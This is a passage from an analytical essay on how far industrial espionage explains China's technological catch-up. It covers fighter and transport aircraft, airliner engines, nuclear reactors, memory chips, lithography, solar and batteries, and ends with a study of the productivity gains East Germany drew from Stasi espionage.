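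A J-20 flew with one WS-15 in early 2022, and another flew with two in June 2023. In January 2026 the manufacturer released pictures of a newly built J-20A, still in yellow primer, with the engine. 19FortyFive took this as a sign that the WS-15 had reached the production line. But on 4 December 2026, two J-20As from a front-line brigade rehearsed for the Zhuhai air show with WS-10s. Newdick (2026), in *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, thinks that the WS-15 may still need work, or that the air force may find the later WS-10s good enough. It is unclear how many aircraft have the new engine. Even if it entered service in 2026, it came 21 years after the F119, a lag nearly twice as long as the J-20's.

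The WS-10 shows how much an engine can improve without theft from the United States. Its designers drew partly on maintenance and technical documents for the Russian AL-31. Early Chinese engines in the J-11, a copy of Russia's Su-27 fighter, reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with every 400 for the Su-27's engines. If each aircraft flies 200 hours a year, a fleet of 500 twin-engined J-20s would need more than 6,600 engine overhauls a year at 30-hour intervals and 500 at 400-hour intervals. No air force could keep up with 6,600, so the WS-10C's service life, which China does not publish, must be far longer than that of the early engines. Outsiders do not have even this indirect evidence for the WS-15.

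### The C-17 and the Y-20

The transport aircraft are a useful check because court records from the Su Bin case date some of the theft. In January 2010, Su marked which C-17 files were worth taking. The Y-20 first flew three years later, in January 2013, and entered service in 2016, about 21 years after the C-17.

China had begun the Y-20 before 2010, so the stolen files probably did not determine its layout. The Y-20 has a high wing, a T-shaped tail and four engines, like the C-17, but so does the Soviet Il-76, which China already operated. Files on testing, loading equipment or the cargo floor could still have been useful in the three years before the first flight, when engineers were turning the layout into an aircraft. Nobody has publicly traced a particular part of the Y-20 to the stolen files.

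The Y-20 can carry about 66 tonnes, according to Chinese figures, and the C-17 about 77. The first Y-20s flew with an old type of Russian engine. Janes' *Chinese WS20 engine likely entering operational service* describes a Chinese replacement that is meant to be more powerful, reliable and economical. There are no reliable figures for the Y-20's cost.

With the Y-20, as with the J-20, China had an airframe years before it had the engine it wanted. This order matches what is known of the theft, because the hackers had also broken into Boeing, which made the C-17's airframe but not its engines. However, China would probably have progressed in the same order without any hacking, because its factories had been making airframes for Western companies for decades and airframes are easier than engines for any country to build.

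### Theft, money or practice

One explanation for the record since 2019 is that China benefited from the theft only after a delay. Files taken around 2010 may have been too advanced for Chinese industry at the time and then become useful as its engineers caught up. This would explain why the J-20 looked disappointing in 2019 and much better by 2025. It also fits the idea that a country gains most from theft when it already knows a good deal.

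The rival explanation is that China advanced mainly through money, Russian help and practice. China's military spending rose from $23 billion in 1991 to $228 billion in 2017. A Washington consultancy now estimates that China spends more each year on military equipment than America does, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. Russia licensed the Su-27 to China and sent experts to teach Chinese workers to assemble it and make key materials. Farley thought such legal cooperation may spread military technology more effectively than the hacking that gets most of the attention.

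The J-16 fighter supports him. It descends from the Su-27, a design China obtained mainly through purchase and licensing. China struggled with this family of aircraft for years. It broke the licence agreement in 2004 to build its own version, had trouble with engines and crashes, and was still buying 24 of the latest Russian model in 2016. But J-16 production grew from about 40 a year in 2020 to about 100 in 2025. China also builds an electronic-warfare version with a similar purpose to the US Navy's Growler, a type of aircraft few countries have. So a Chinese factory could expand quickly and produce advanced variants without a stolen American airframe design. J-20 output grew sixfold, compared with two and a half times for the J-16, but from a lower starting point and at an earlier stage of production.

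Farley also pointed out that China, though behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of every other country. China has also stolen more than those countries, but theft may not explain its lead, because they had other reasons for falling behind. Russia also examined the F-117 wreck, but it has less money than China, and RUSI considers China's electronics and software industry far more capable and better funded. Britain, Italy and Japan could buy the F-35, so they had less need to build a stealth fighter of their own. China had the money to build one and needed to, since no country would sell it one.

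Money and practice were probably the main causes of China's progress. China advanced quickly even where it had no known American original to copy, but slowly in engines, for which it probably had stolen schematics. Theft may still have saved a year or two of testing on the J-20, and more on parts that outsiders cannot see, but theft is unlikely to account for most of the progress since 2019.

More detailed evidence could settle how much the theft contributed. Researchers could compare components within one aircraft to see whether those covered by stolen files improved sooner than equally difficult components that weren't. They would need dated Chinese design records, because a change soon after a theft would suggest a link, while an earlier change could not have resulted from that theft. Development budgets would show whether China spent less than the United States on the same task.

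Examining a Chinese aircraft up close might also help, because an American mistake repeated in it, or a bracket that made sense only in the American aircraft, would be hard to explain except by copying. The J-35A that arrived in Zhuhai in November 2026 had its maker's emblem on its tail instead of the air force's, which observers quoted by Sun took as a sign that it may be exported. If China sells it abroad, foreign engineers may eventually be able to compare it with the drawings that Lockheed lost.

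## Industry cases: wind turbines, airliners, reactors and chips

Civilian industries provide better evidence than air forces do because companies publish prices and sales and sue one another, and customers find out whether a product works. A researcher can sometimes trace a single theft to a product and then examine what else contributed to it.

Political scientists call this process tracing, and one of them, Stephen Van Evera, named two of its tests. A hoop test can rule out an explanation but cannot confirm it. Stolen files cannot have shaped a design that was settled before the theft, and they may not have affected a later one either. A smoking-gun test can confirm an explanation, as when an investigator finds stolen code inside a machine, but failing to find such code does not prove the maker innocent. Most public evidence on Chinese espionage passes only a hoop test. Even proof that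 a firm used stolen material does not show whether, or how much later, it could have bought the same technology or developed it itself.

### Sinovel's turbines

In early 2011 Sinovel was China's largest wind turbine maker. It bought control equipment from the American company AMSC, then called American Superconductor, and had contracted to buy more than $800 million of its products and services. AMSC's software regulated the flow of electricity from the turbines to the grid. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group* describes how two Sinovel managers persuaded Dejan Karabasevic, head of automation engineering at an Austrian subsidiary of AMSC, to join Sinovel and bring the software with him. On 7 March he downloaded the source code from a computer in Wisconsin to one in Klagenfurt. According to the charge quoted in Green Building Advisor's *A Chinese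 Firm Is Convicted of Stealing Trade Secrets*, Sinovel copied software compiled from that code into a turbine in Charlestown, Massachusetts, on about 25 October.

A jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018, so in this case there is direct evidence of theft that has held up at trial. Sinovel faced few of the usual obstacles to using what was stolen. It already had the turbines for which AMSC had written the code, and needed no new alloy, tool or test rig to run it. The charge describes the code as "stolen and modified", so someone had to adapt it, but Sinovel had hired an engineer who knew it well.

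Sinovel's gain is harder to measure. The court found that AMSC had lost more than $550 million, and AMSC cut almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce, but these losses do not show how much Sinovel gained. The $800 million in contracts does not show this either, because a firm with stolen software still has to make or buy the electronics that run it. Caixin Global's *Major Chinese Wind Power Firm Convicted of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2018) reported that Sinovel told the stock exchange it had asked to end the contract because AMSC's products had not met the requirements of their agreement. That is no defence to theft, but if it was true, Sinovel might have looked for another supplier anyway, which would make the theft worth less to it.

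Sinovel paid the maximum fine of $1.5 million and agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million, about a tenth of the loss the court had found.

Sinovel's sales nevertheless collapsed in a slump in the Chinese market, regulators punished it for falsifying its 2011 accounts, and the Shanghai exchange delisted it in 2020. In the same years, other Chinese firms became some of the world's largest turbine makers. One of them, Goldwind, learned to make turbines by licensing German designs, then bought Vensys, the German firm behind its later designs. China closed its gap in wind turbines, but Sinovel, which a court found had used stolen code, contributed little to that after 2011.

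Also, an insider acting for a company carried out the theft. No hacker was involved, and no state role has been proven. The case is good evidence of how quickly a firm can use stolen software on hardware it already owns, but much weaker evidence of what hackers achieved.

### The C919 and its engines

Hackers did play a large part in the case of the C919, a single-aisle airliner that the state-owned company COMAC built to compete with the Airbus A320 and Boeing 737. In December 2009 COMAC chose CFM, a joint venture of General Electric and the French company Safran, to supply the engine. CFM was developing a new engine called the Leap and agreed to make a version of it, the Leap-1C, for the C919.

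Within weeks, by 8 January 2010, hackers working for the Jiangsu department of the MSS had broken into Capstone Turbine, a maker of gas turbines in Los Angeles, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*. Over the next five years they allegedly broke into the French partner and into companies in Arizona, Massachusetts and Oregon that made parts for the engine. An employee in the French firm's Suzhou office helped them by infecting a computer there with malware in January 2014. When the police warned the company about the malware a month later, the office's head of information technology and security tipped off the hackers, who had the incriminating web domain deleted the same day.

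In a 2019 report, the security firm CrowdStrike combined these charges with its own intelligence. According to Roll Call's *Underground hackers and spies helped China steal jet secrets* (2019), it thought COMAC had probably told the ministry which companies to target. CrowdStrike believed the final aim was to make every component of the C919 in China, according to *Building China's Comac C919 airplane involved a lot of hacking, report says*. The most important component was the engine. China was already developing a replacement for the Leap-1C, the CJ-1000A, and CrowdStrike judged it highly likely that the hacking had knocked "several years and potentially billions of dollars off of its development time", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Researchers reveal the cyber campaign that built China's new airliner*. This is one of the few public estimates of what China gained from a particular hacking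 campaign.

CrowdStrike's evidence that the hacking helped China build the CJ-1000A is thin. The dates are consistent with the claim, since the intrusions came before the first CJ-1000A and soon after the CFM deal. The engine also resembles the Leap in its dimensions and fan blades, but engines built for the same aircraft will be about the same size whether or not their designers have seen stolen drawings. An unusual cooling passage copied from the Leap would be much better evidence, but nobody has published one. The Justice Department also said little in its announcement about which files the hackers obtained, so outsiders know less about this theft than about the one at Boeing.

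The engine's later history does not support the idea that theft closed the gap. China had planned to have the CJ-1000A in commercial use by 2025. In *Made in China 2025*, a review by the staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian (2025) found that the engine was still in trials and had not yet been tested on a C919. 于 (2026), in *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步*, reports that by the end of November 2026 it had passed most of the tests required for certification, many of them on the ground. A source at China's certification body hoped for approval in 2027 or 2028. COMAC must then fit the engine to the C919 and show again that the structure, wing and flight controls work with it. Every C919 in airline service still uses the Leap-1C.

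CFM launched the Leap programme in 2008 and had the first version certified seven years later, in 2015. If China began the CJ-1000A in 2010, soon after the CFM deal, certification in 2027 or 2028 will have taken it 17 or 18 years. The Leap entered service in 2016, and analysts quoted by Kok (2026), in *Why China is racing to develop its own commercial jet engine*, expected mass production of the CJ-1000A around 2030, a lag of about 14 years. CrowdStrike could still be right that the lag would have been several years longer without the hacking, but the hacking did not come close to removing it.

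The Trump administration inadvertently tested whether China had a working copy of the Leap-1C engine when it suspended sales to the country in May 2025. It lifted the ban in July. According to figures Kok cites, COMAC had hoped to deliver up to 75 C919s that year and delivered 13. The ban cannot explain the whole shortfall, since COMAC had stockpiled engines and had other trouble with parts. But if China had a working copy, it would have had strong reason to introduce it that summer.

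Two of Kok's analysts say the hardest part is advanced materials. A turbine blade has to survive temperatures of 1,600°C and a pull of 10 to 30 tonnes for thousands of hours, and China struggles to make the necessary alloys and ceramics consistently in large quantities. Making military engines has only partly prepared China to make airliner engines, because air forces accept more fuel use, more frequent overhauls and more failures than airlines do.

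Legal channels ran into the same difficulty. The C919's avionics come from a joint venture between General Electric and a Chinese state company, and COMAC's partners and suppliers include many of the best firms in the industry. Yet Blaugher and colleagues conclude that several such ventures did not overcome the technical barriers for China, because a few established firms closely guard the essential know-how. If neither partners nor hackers could supply that know-how, the firms' documents probably did not contain it.

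Specialists disagree about the prospects of China's CJ-1000A engine. Shukor Yusof, an aviation analyst, told Kok that China will eventually have a safe and reliable engine. Richard Aboulafia, an American consultant, doubts that it will match Western engines for reliability or that Western makers will stop improving theirs. He thinks it could end up as a backup for use if the West cuts off supplies. The designers aim for fuel consumption 7 per cent below the Leap-1C's, but nobody will know whether they have succeeded until airlines fly with the engine. Even a mediocre engine would have prevented the stoppage of 2025, so the CJ-1000A could give China the protection against supply cutoffs that it most needs without closing the performance gap.

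### Westinghouse's AP1000

Chinese hackers stole from Westinghouse when it was already handing over its AP1000 nuclear reactor technology to China under contract. China chose the design in 2006 and ordered four reactors the next year. The deal included a transfer of technology to a Chinese state company, which would own the rights to the larger reactors it developed from the design. In November 2010 the *Financial Times* reported that Westinghouse had delivered more than 75,000 documents as the first part of this transfer.

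In the same year, one of the army hackers indicted in 2014 allegedly took the pipe specifications. Prosecutors said a competitor could use them to build a similar plant without paying to design the pipes itself. From 2010 to 2012, the group also took at least 1.4 gigabytes of data, or about 700,000 pages of emails and attachments.

The Chinese buyer might still have had reasons to steal, even though it already had 75,000 documents. Westinghouse may have held back the pipe specifications or planned to charge for them later. The managers' emails were probably worth more, since Westinghouse was negotiating further transfers and Chinese officials could learn what terms it would accept. If the emails helped them negotiate, the theft may have made the legal transfer cheaper or larger, an effect that would not be visible in the reactor itself.

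Even without the hacking, China's contract with Westinghouse would have given it the documents, four building sites and engineers to consult when something did not fit. The hacking alone would have given it some pipe drawings and a great deal of email, which are not enough to build a reactor.

China learned things on the building sites that were in no document, because nobody had built an AP1000 before. The first one, at Sanmen, took more than nine years and began commercial operation in September 2018. The first in the United States, at Vogtle in Georgia, took more than ten years and began in July 2023. China finished first mainly because it had started four years earlier. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017 because of the cost of its American projects, and by then Chinese builders had as much practical experience of the design as anyone.

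China has since developed a larger reactor from the AP1000. But its main export model is the Hualong One, which descends from reactors that France sold to China in the 1980s. So the hacking at Westinghouse can explain very little of China's rise in nuclear power, even if it saved the buyers money.

### Memory chips

The strongest evidence that stolen secrets helped China close a gap comes from DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States have long dominated this market. In 2016 Chinese local governments backed two new firms, Fujian Jinhua and CXMT, to compete with them. Prosecutors later accused both firms of using rivals' secrets, which hired engineers had brought with them.

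Jinhua paid UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, to develop memory technology for it, and UMC hired people from Micron's subsidiary in Taiwan. One of them had downloaded more than 900 confidential files. The US Justice Department valued the secrets at up to $8.75 billion when it announced charges in November 2018. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Jinhua went to trial, and in 2024 a judge acquitted it because prosecutors had not proved their case.

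The acquittal came too late to help Jinhua. In October 2018 the US Commerce Department had barred American companies from supplying it, and their engineers left the half-equipped factory. Whatever Jinhua had received from UMC was of little use without machines. Since the ban was largely a response to the alleged theft, Jinhua would probably have done better with a slower, honest development programme.

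CXMT got further. South Korean prosecutors say it planned from its founding to recruit key people from Samsung, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prosecutors Indict Former Samsung Executive and Others for Leaking 'K-Semiconductor' Technology*. Samsung was then the only company mass-producing "10-nanometre-class" DRAM (with features 10 to 19 nanometres wide), and had spent 1.6 trillion won developing it. A Samsung researcher allegedly copied the details of hundreds of manufacturing steps before he moved to CXMT. The company also obtained technology from SK Hynix, and its engineers kept modifying and testing the process to suit their own factory. Prosecutors say CXMT achieved mass production in 2023, seven years after Samsung.

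Most of this rests on the prosecution's account, but insiders have since supported it in court. TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026) reports that a former Samsung engineer testified that the leaked technology let CXMT skip years of research. 채 (2026), in *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*, reports that a former Samsung manager, appealing against a long sentence, admitted for the first time that the process CXMT used was Samsung's. A defendant seeking leniency has a reason to say what the court wants to hear, but this admission is specific and concerns something he was in a position to know.

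A list of process steps is unusually valuable in chipmaking because so many steps have to work in sequence. If a memory chip goes through 600 steps and each one succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, only 55 per cent of the chips survive. If the success rate per step rises to 99.99 per cent, 94 per cent survive. That improvement comes from small adjustments of temperature, gas and timing, which the leader found by spoiling many chips. The list records these adjustments, but not always the reasons for them. A follower with different machines has to adjust the process again, as CXMT's engineers did, and it helps to have people who know the reasons.

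CXMT itself said in 2019 that it had started from the designs of Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and had acquired about 10 million of Qimonda's documents. Those files may have shortened the first stage of development, but they were too old to explain well how CXMT reached Samsung's newer process. CXMT also had money, starting with the equivalent of 2.6 trillion won from a local government. The engineers it hired brought both the recipe and the skill to apply it, so it is impossible to separate the theft's contribution from that of the hiring.

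*中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026) gives the research firm Counterpoint's estimates of each company's share of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

| Company | Share of DRAM revenue |
|---|---|
| Samsung | 38% |
| SK Hynix | 29% |
| Micron | 21% |
| CXMT | 9% |
| All others, including Jinhua | 3% |

CXMT's share was 5 per cent a year earlier. Its second-quarter share is less certain, because 박 puts it at 10 per cent, while *CXMT emerges as fastest-growing DRAM supplier* (Chen, 2026) had reported 7 per cent from the same research firm. On either figure, China has gone from almost nothing to a clear fourth place in about ten years.

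CXMT's profits are a poor guide to its technology. Its revenue grew by 613 per cent in a year, but the whole market grew by 369 per cent, mostly because demand from AI data centres drove up prices while the volume of chips shipped hardly changed. In such a shortage even a maker with high costs does well, and CXMT reported a gross margin of almost 90 per cent. Counterpoint expects CXMT's share to fall if Samsung and SK Hynix sell more HBM4, the newest kind of stacked memory for AI chips. The Korean firms are still well ahead in this most advanced part of the market.

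The boom also makes each year saved look very valuable. CXMT's gross profit in that quarter was about 106 billion yuan, or nearly $16 billion. Samsung had spent a little over $1 billion developing the original process. If the leak brought CXMT to market even two years sooner, it may have allowed the company to sell memory in the industry's best year ever instead of missing it. Nobody could have predicted the boom in 2016, so much of the payoff came from luck.

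The prosecutors' estimates of the damage are less convincing. They used changes in market share to estimate that Samsung lost about 5 trillion won in sales in 2024. In effect, they attributed the whole shift to the leak, although a well-funded Chinese firm would eventually have taken some sales without it.

### The gap in lithography

Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, are the chip industry's equivalent of jet engines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips economically.

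In 2019 an American court awarded ASML $845 million against XTAL, a company that former ASML employees had founded with stolen software. XTAL had Chinese funding, but ASML rejected descriptions of the case as Chinese state espionage. In 2023 ASML disclosed that a former employee in China had taken data about its products. Neither theft is publicly known to have included a complete machine design, and a design alone would probably not have been enough to build a machine. The mirrors, for example, come from the German company Zeiss, which took decades to learn to polish them.

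China has made more progress by hiring. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Shenzhen team that included former ASML engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year, partly by taking apart older equipment. The machine produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

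The size of the gap depends on the milestone. ASML had its first prototype in 2001, so by that measure China was 24 years behind. ASML's customers sold their first EUV-made chips in about 2019, and the Chinese machine is forecast to make chips between 2028 and 2030. If it does, the lag will have fallen to 9 to 11 years, which would be a remarkable improvement.

Chinese factories still depend heavily on foreign equipment. Blaugher and colleagues report that Chinese toolmakers met 16 per cent of domestic demand in late 2024, although the target had been 50 per cent by 2020. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, has produced 7-nanometre chips by pushing older, legally bought lithography machines to their limits, which makes production considerably less efficient. The Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China’s Industrial Policies* (June 2026) still lists advanced logic chips,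 which do the calculating in phones and data centres, among the fields where China lags. Export controls account for some of this lag, so not all of it reflects how hard the technology is to copy.

### Where China leads

China's greatest successes are in industries with much less documented theft. Of these, only the solar panel industry has a famous hacking case, in which Chinese army hackers broke into SolarWorld in 2012 and took production data as well as legal advice. China already made more than half of the world's solar panels by then, so this theft cannot explain how it became the largest producer. The theft might have helped Chinese firms adopt PERC, a more efficient type of cell that SolarWorld was early to produce and Chinese firms later made in enormous numbers. However, PERC came from the University of New South Wales in Australia, which had published the idea in the 1980s and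 had trained several founders and chief engineers of Chinese solar companies.

Scholars of the solar industry hardly mention espionage. Arnaud de la Tour, Matthieu Glachant and Yann Ménière found in 2011 that Chinese firms had acquired the technology mainly by buying production equipment on the open market and recruiting executives who had studied or worked abroad. In his history of solar power, Gregory Nemet attributes its fall in price to American research, German subsidies that created a market, and Chinese manufacturers who expanded and cut costs faster than anyone else. These scholars were not looking for hidden thefts and could have missed some. But equipment suppliers sold the same machines to everyone, so there was less to steal than in an industry where each firm keeps its process secret.

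The battery industry has a similar history. Before Zeng Yuqun founded CATL, now the world's largest maker of car batteries, his previous company licensed a battery design from Bell Labs in the United States. The batteries swelled after repeated recharging, and Zeng's team had to change the chemistry to stop it. A thief with the same design would have had the same problem, which even the design's legal owner had not solved.

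Thefts have occurred in this field too. In 2024 a Canadian businessman living in China admitted trying to sell secrets about a Tesla battery assembly line. Employees of Apple's car project and of an American maker of battery materials have also pleaded guilty to taking secrets before leaving for jobs in China. All of them were insiders, and the cases date from 2018 or later, when Chinese firms were already very large producers of batteries and electric cars.

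Researchers mostly attribute China's success in these fields to money, scale and rivalry. Scott Kennedy of CSIS estimated that the Chinese government gave the electric car industry about $231 billion in support between 2009 and 2023. Dozens of firms competed for that support and for customers, and many failed. Blaugher and colleagues credit long-term government help, economies of scale and firms that controlled their whole supply chain. They give much the same explanation for DJI, which has almost 70 per cent of the world's commercial drone market. They also list forced technology transfer among the policies, so they do not portray the success as home-grown.

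### Does theft track catching up?

| Industry | Publicly known theft | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | One major hack, after China had become the largest producer | Leads the world |
| Electric cars and batteries | A few insiders, mostly late | Leads the world |
| Commercial drones | Little or none | Leads the world |
| Memory chips | Process secrets, through hired engineers | Fourth-largest maker, with 9% of revenue |
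| Airliner engines | Five years of hacking, and insiders | No certified engine for the C919 |
| Lithography | Insiders and hired engineers | No EUV machine in production |

In the table, the industries with more theft seem to have had less success. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* finds broadly the same order of success without looking at theft. For instance, it finds that Chinese firms still lag in global competitiveness in aerospace equipment and high-end semiconductors. But thieves target fields where they are behind, and a battery company that leads the world has little reason to hack its rivals, so this pattern doesn't show that theft is useless.

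Comparing progress in fields with heavy theft to progress in fields with none can be misleading. Suppose a country is 20 years behind in engines and 10 years behind in batteries. Over the next decade, its own efforts would close the engine gap by 3 years and the battery gap by 7. Its hackers attack only the engine makers, and this closes the engine gap by another 2 years. An observer sees 5 years of progress in engines and 7 in batteries, and concludes that theft set the country back 2 years, when it actually closed the engine gap by an extra 2.

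This error works against the opposite one, which is to credit theft with progress that came from state funding in the same fields. Nobody knows which is larger. The public record adds a third error because American prosecutors and security firms look hardest at the industries the US government cares about, so a theft in a less sensitive industry may never become known.

The comparison is still evidence against the strongest claims about theft's effect. Blaugher and colleagues found that China missed its goals mainly where a few strong foreign firms dominated the market and tightly controlled specialised intellectual property. If secret documents were the main barrier in such industries, theft should have been especially effective there. Engines and lithography are both such industries, and the gaps in both remain wide after many years of theft or attempted theft. China's lead in solar panels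 and batteries, meanwhile, shows that it can overtake the West without much known theft when the technology is for sale and firms compete on cost.

People who think theft was decisive usually have particular companies in mind. ITIF points out that companies had spent about $120 million developing the can coatings that Xiaorong You stole, and that You and her Chinese partners received millions of dollars in grants for a new company to compete with them. If the FBI had not intervened, that company could have started with a finished formula and almost none of the research costs. The job losses at AMSC were real, as were China's subsidies, and theft can ruin one firm or create another even if it hardly changes the technology gap between countries.

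Whether theft changes the national technology gap depends partly on how many firms the country has in that industry. China had many turbine makers, so its wind industry did not need Sinovel. But it has only one large DRAM maker, CXMT. If CXMT owes its process to Samsung's secrets, most of China's position in DRAM does too, and a delay at CXMT would have delayed China's progress in DRAM as a whole.

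The two memory-chip makers, Jinhua and CXMT, both had state money, and both allegedly had access to an industry leader's secrets. CXMT could still buy foreign machines and had hired the engineers to adapt the process to them, while Jinhua lost its access to American equipment before production had properly begun. Two firms are too few to prove a rule, but access to machines accounts for most of the difference between CXMT's 9 per cent of the world market and Jinhua's share of almost nothing.

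## Cold War archives: what East Germany and the Soviet Union gained from theft

In most of the Chinese cases, nobody outside China can see who received the files after they left the victim's network. East Germany was just as secretive, but it ceased to exist in 1990 and its records survived. Its secret police, the Ministry for State Security or Stasi, left an electronic register of the industrial information that its agents in the West had delivered, and its statistical office left confidential figures on output, jobs and investment. Researchers can therefore compare the information spies delivered about each industry with changes in that industry's productivity.

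In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimated how industrial espionage affected East Germany's productivity from 1970 to 1989. They found that without the espionage, the ratio of East German to West German total factor productivity (TFP) would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War.

The effect of theft is also easier to isolate in East Germany than in China, because most other channels for acquiring Western technology were closed. Western countries restricted high-technology exports to the communist bloc through a committee called CoCom. Western firms invested little in East Germany, and few engineers could move between the two sides after the Berlin Wall went up in 1961.

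### The Stasi's register

The register lists 189,725 items that arrived between 1968 and 1989, or about 8,600 a year. In an earlier draft, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) describe how the Stasi handled them. By 1988 its science and technology section had about 260 full-time staff. When an item arrived, evaluators recorded the date, source and keywords, then passed it to state firms and research institutes that might want it.

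Firms could also request specific material. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, who ran the optics and electronics maker Carl Zeiss Jena, applied for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. In 1988 several agents delivered material that partly met the request. The Stasi had a branch office inside the company. Like Su Bin's yellow highlighting, this system let a specialist say what he needed before the thieves took it.

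A few people supplied much of the material. The register identifies 2,968 informants, and at least half of them delivered no more than four items each. The top 20 delivered about 42,500 items, more than a fifth of the total. The most productive, code-named Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and delivered 5,344.

To link items to industries, the economists took the 2,000 most common keywords and assigned as many as they could to 16 sectors. In one example from the online appendix to Glitz and Meyersson, an item with the keywords "optoelectronics", "crystal growing" and "chemistry" counted towards both electronics and chemicals. In another, an item about a bucket-wheel excavator matched no sector because its specific keywords were too rare. The economists could place 151,627 items, about 80 per cent of the total. Of these, 100,279 concerned computers and electronics.

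### From stolen items to productivity

Glitz and Meyersson calculated the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) in each sector in East and West Germany. For example, if output per worker rises by 10 per cent, capital per worker by 12 per cent, and capital earns a third of income, TFP has risen by about 6 per cent. The economists could convert East German output into Western money because many East German goods had prices in both currencies around the monetary union of July 1990.

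They then estimated an equation of this form:

change in gap = a × stolen items + b × patent gap + c × starting gap + sector effect + year effect + error

The gap is the logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German TFP, and its change is measured over the next three years. "Stolen items" is the number that arrived in the previous three years per million euros of the sector's output. Patent applications are a proxy for each country's own research. The equation includes the starting gap because sectors that are far behind tend to catch up anyway. The sector effect accounts for permanent characteristics of each sector, and the year effect accounts for events that affected all sectors at once. If theft helped narrow the gap, *a* should be negative.

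The main published estimate of *a* is −0.052, which means that one more item per million euros of output was associated with a fall of about 5 per cent in the ratio of West German to East German productivity over the next three years. ITIF puts the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in the inflow at 7.3 percentage points. When productivity is measured as output per worker, about four-fifths of the narrowing came from faster growth in the East and the rest from slower growth in the West. East Germany could therefore gain from a stolen process without West Germany losing as much.

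The main difficulty is that the Stasi chose its targets. If it sent agents into sectors that it expected to fall behind, heavy theft would coincide with a widening gap, and the equation would understate the effect of theft. If it preferred sectors that were about to catch up, the equation would overstate the effect. The patent figures and sector effects correct for some of this bias. Glitz and Meyersson also ran two tests that use only changes in the inflow that the Stasi probably did not choose at the time.

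One test predicts each sector's inflow from where informants already active in 1970 worked. An engineer the Stasi had recruited at a chemical company would keep reporting on chemicals even if the leadership in Berlin had other priorities by 1985. The estimate then grows in magnitude to −0.072. The other test uses informants who stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired, lost their jobs or feared arrest, and gives an estimate of −0.120. Both results suggest that the Stasi tended to target sectors that were falling behind. But the second estimate may be too large, because West German counterintelligence may have worked hardest in the sectors that were about to advance.

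In the 2017 draft, the economists also looked for a link between the Stasi's inflow of information and the gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, none of which had received the files. They found no clear link, which makes it less likely that agents happened to report most on sectors where West Germany was slowing down.

The result is weaker in some of the many additional checks in the appendix. The p-value in the table is the chance of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if theft had no effect.

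| Version | Estimate of *a* | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Main version, three-year changes | −0.052 | 0.01 |
| Three-year periods that do not overlap | −0.053 | 0.05 |
| Only informants active in 1970 | −0.072 | 0.15 |
| Informants who stopped reporting | −0.120 | 0.15 |
| One-year changes | −0.032 | 0.11 |
| Five-year changes | −0.034 | 0.30 |
| Five-year changes, without electronics | −0.008 | 0.69 |
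| Stolen items per worker instead of per euro of output | −0.017 | 0.48 |

All the estimates in the table are negative, but several are too imprecise to rule out no effect, partly because the data cover only 16 sectors. The way the economists calculated TFP made little difference, since 20 variants of that calculation gave estimates between −0.042 and −0.054. The doubts are about how long the benefit lasted and how much of it came from electronics. The study is good evidence that theft raised East German productivity, but the 13.3 per cent figure should carry a wide margin of error.

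### How much 13.3 per cent was worth

The economists estimated the overall effect by using their equation to recalculate East German productivity up to 1989 with no inflow of stolen items in any sector. For illustration, if the ratio of East to West German productivity was 0.30 in 1989, it would have been 0.26 without the theft. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) describes the same result as productivity about 15 per cent higher than it would have been. In this example, twenty years of spying closed 4 of the 74 percentage points separating East Germany from parity with West Germany, and East Germany still got less than a third as much out of the same labour and capital.

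The gain looks very large, however, compared with East Germany's own progress. TFP in the average East German sector rose by about 3.8 per cent every three years. At that pace, a 15 per cent gain takes about eleven years. Either stolen information accounted for a large part of East Germany's productivity growth, or the estimate is too high.

The American Economic Association puts the returns from East Germany's industrial espionage at roughly 10 billion euros a year. Horst Vogel, who had run the Stasi's science and technology section, recalled a much lower internal estimate of a little over 1.5 billion East German marks a year at the end of the 1980s. The gap is surprising because intelligence agencies rarely underestimate their own usefulness. The Stasi may have counted only projects it could name and missed benefits that spread from one factory to another, or the higher estimate may include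 gains that came from other sources, such as smuggled machines. The spying itself was cheap relative to either estimate, with an operating budget of about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. That budget excludes what East German industry spent on trying to use the results.

The gain is easy to miss in a simple comparison of sectors. The table gives averages for 1970 to 1989, and a plus sign means East Germany fell further behind.

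| Sector | Stolen items per million euros of output | East German TFP as a share of West German | Change in gap every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and electronics | 5.3 | 12% | +3.5% |
| Rubber and plastics | 3.0 | 17% | +6.7% |
| Furniture, jewellery and musical instruments | 2.9 | 6% | −6.2% |
| Chemicals | 2.2 | 13% | +2.0% |
| Machine building | 0.5 | 26% | −3.9% |
| Mining | 0.2 | 78% | −6.1% |

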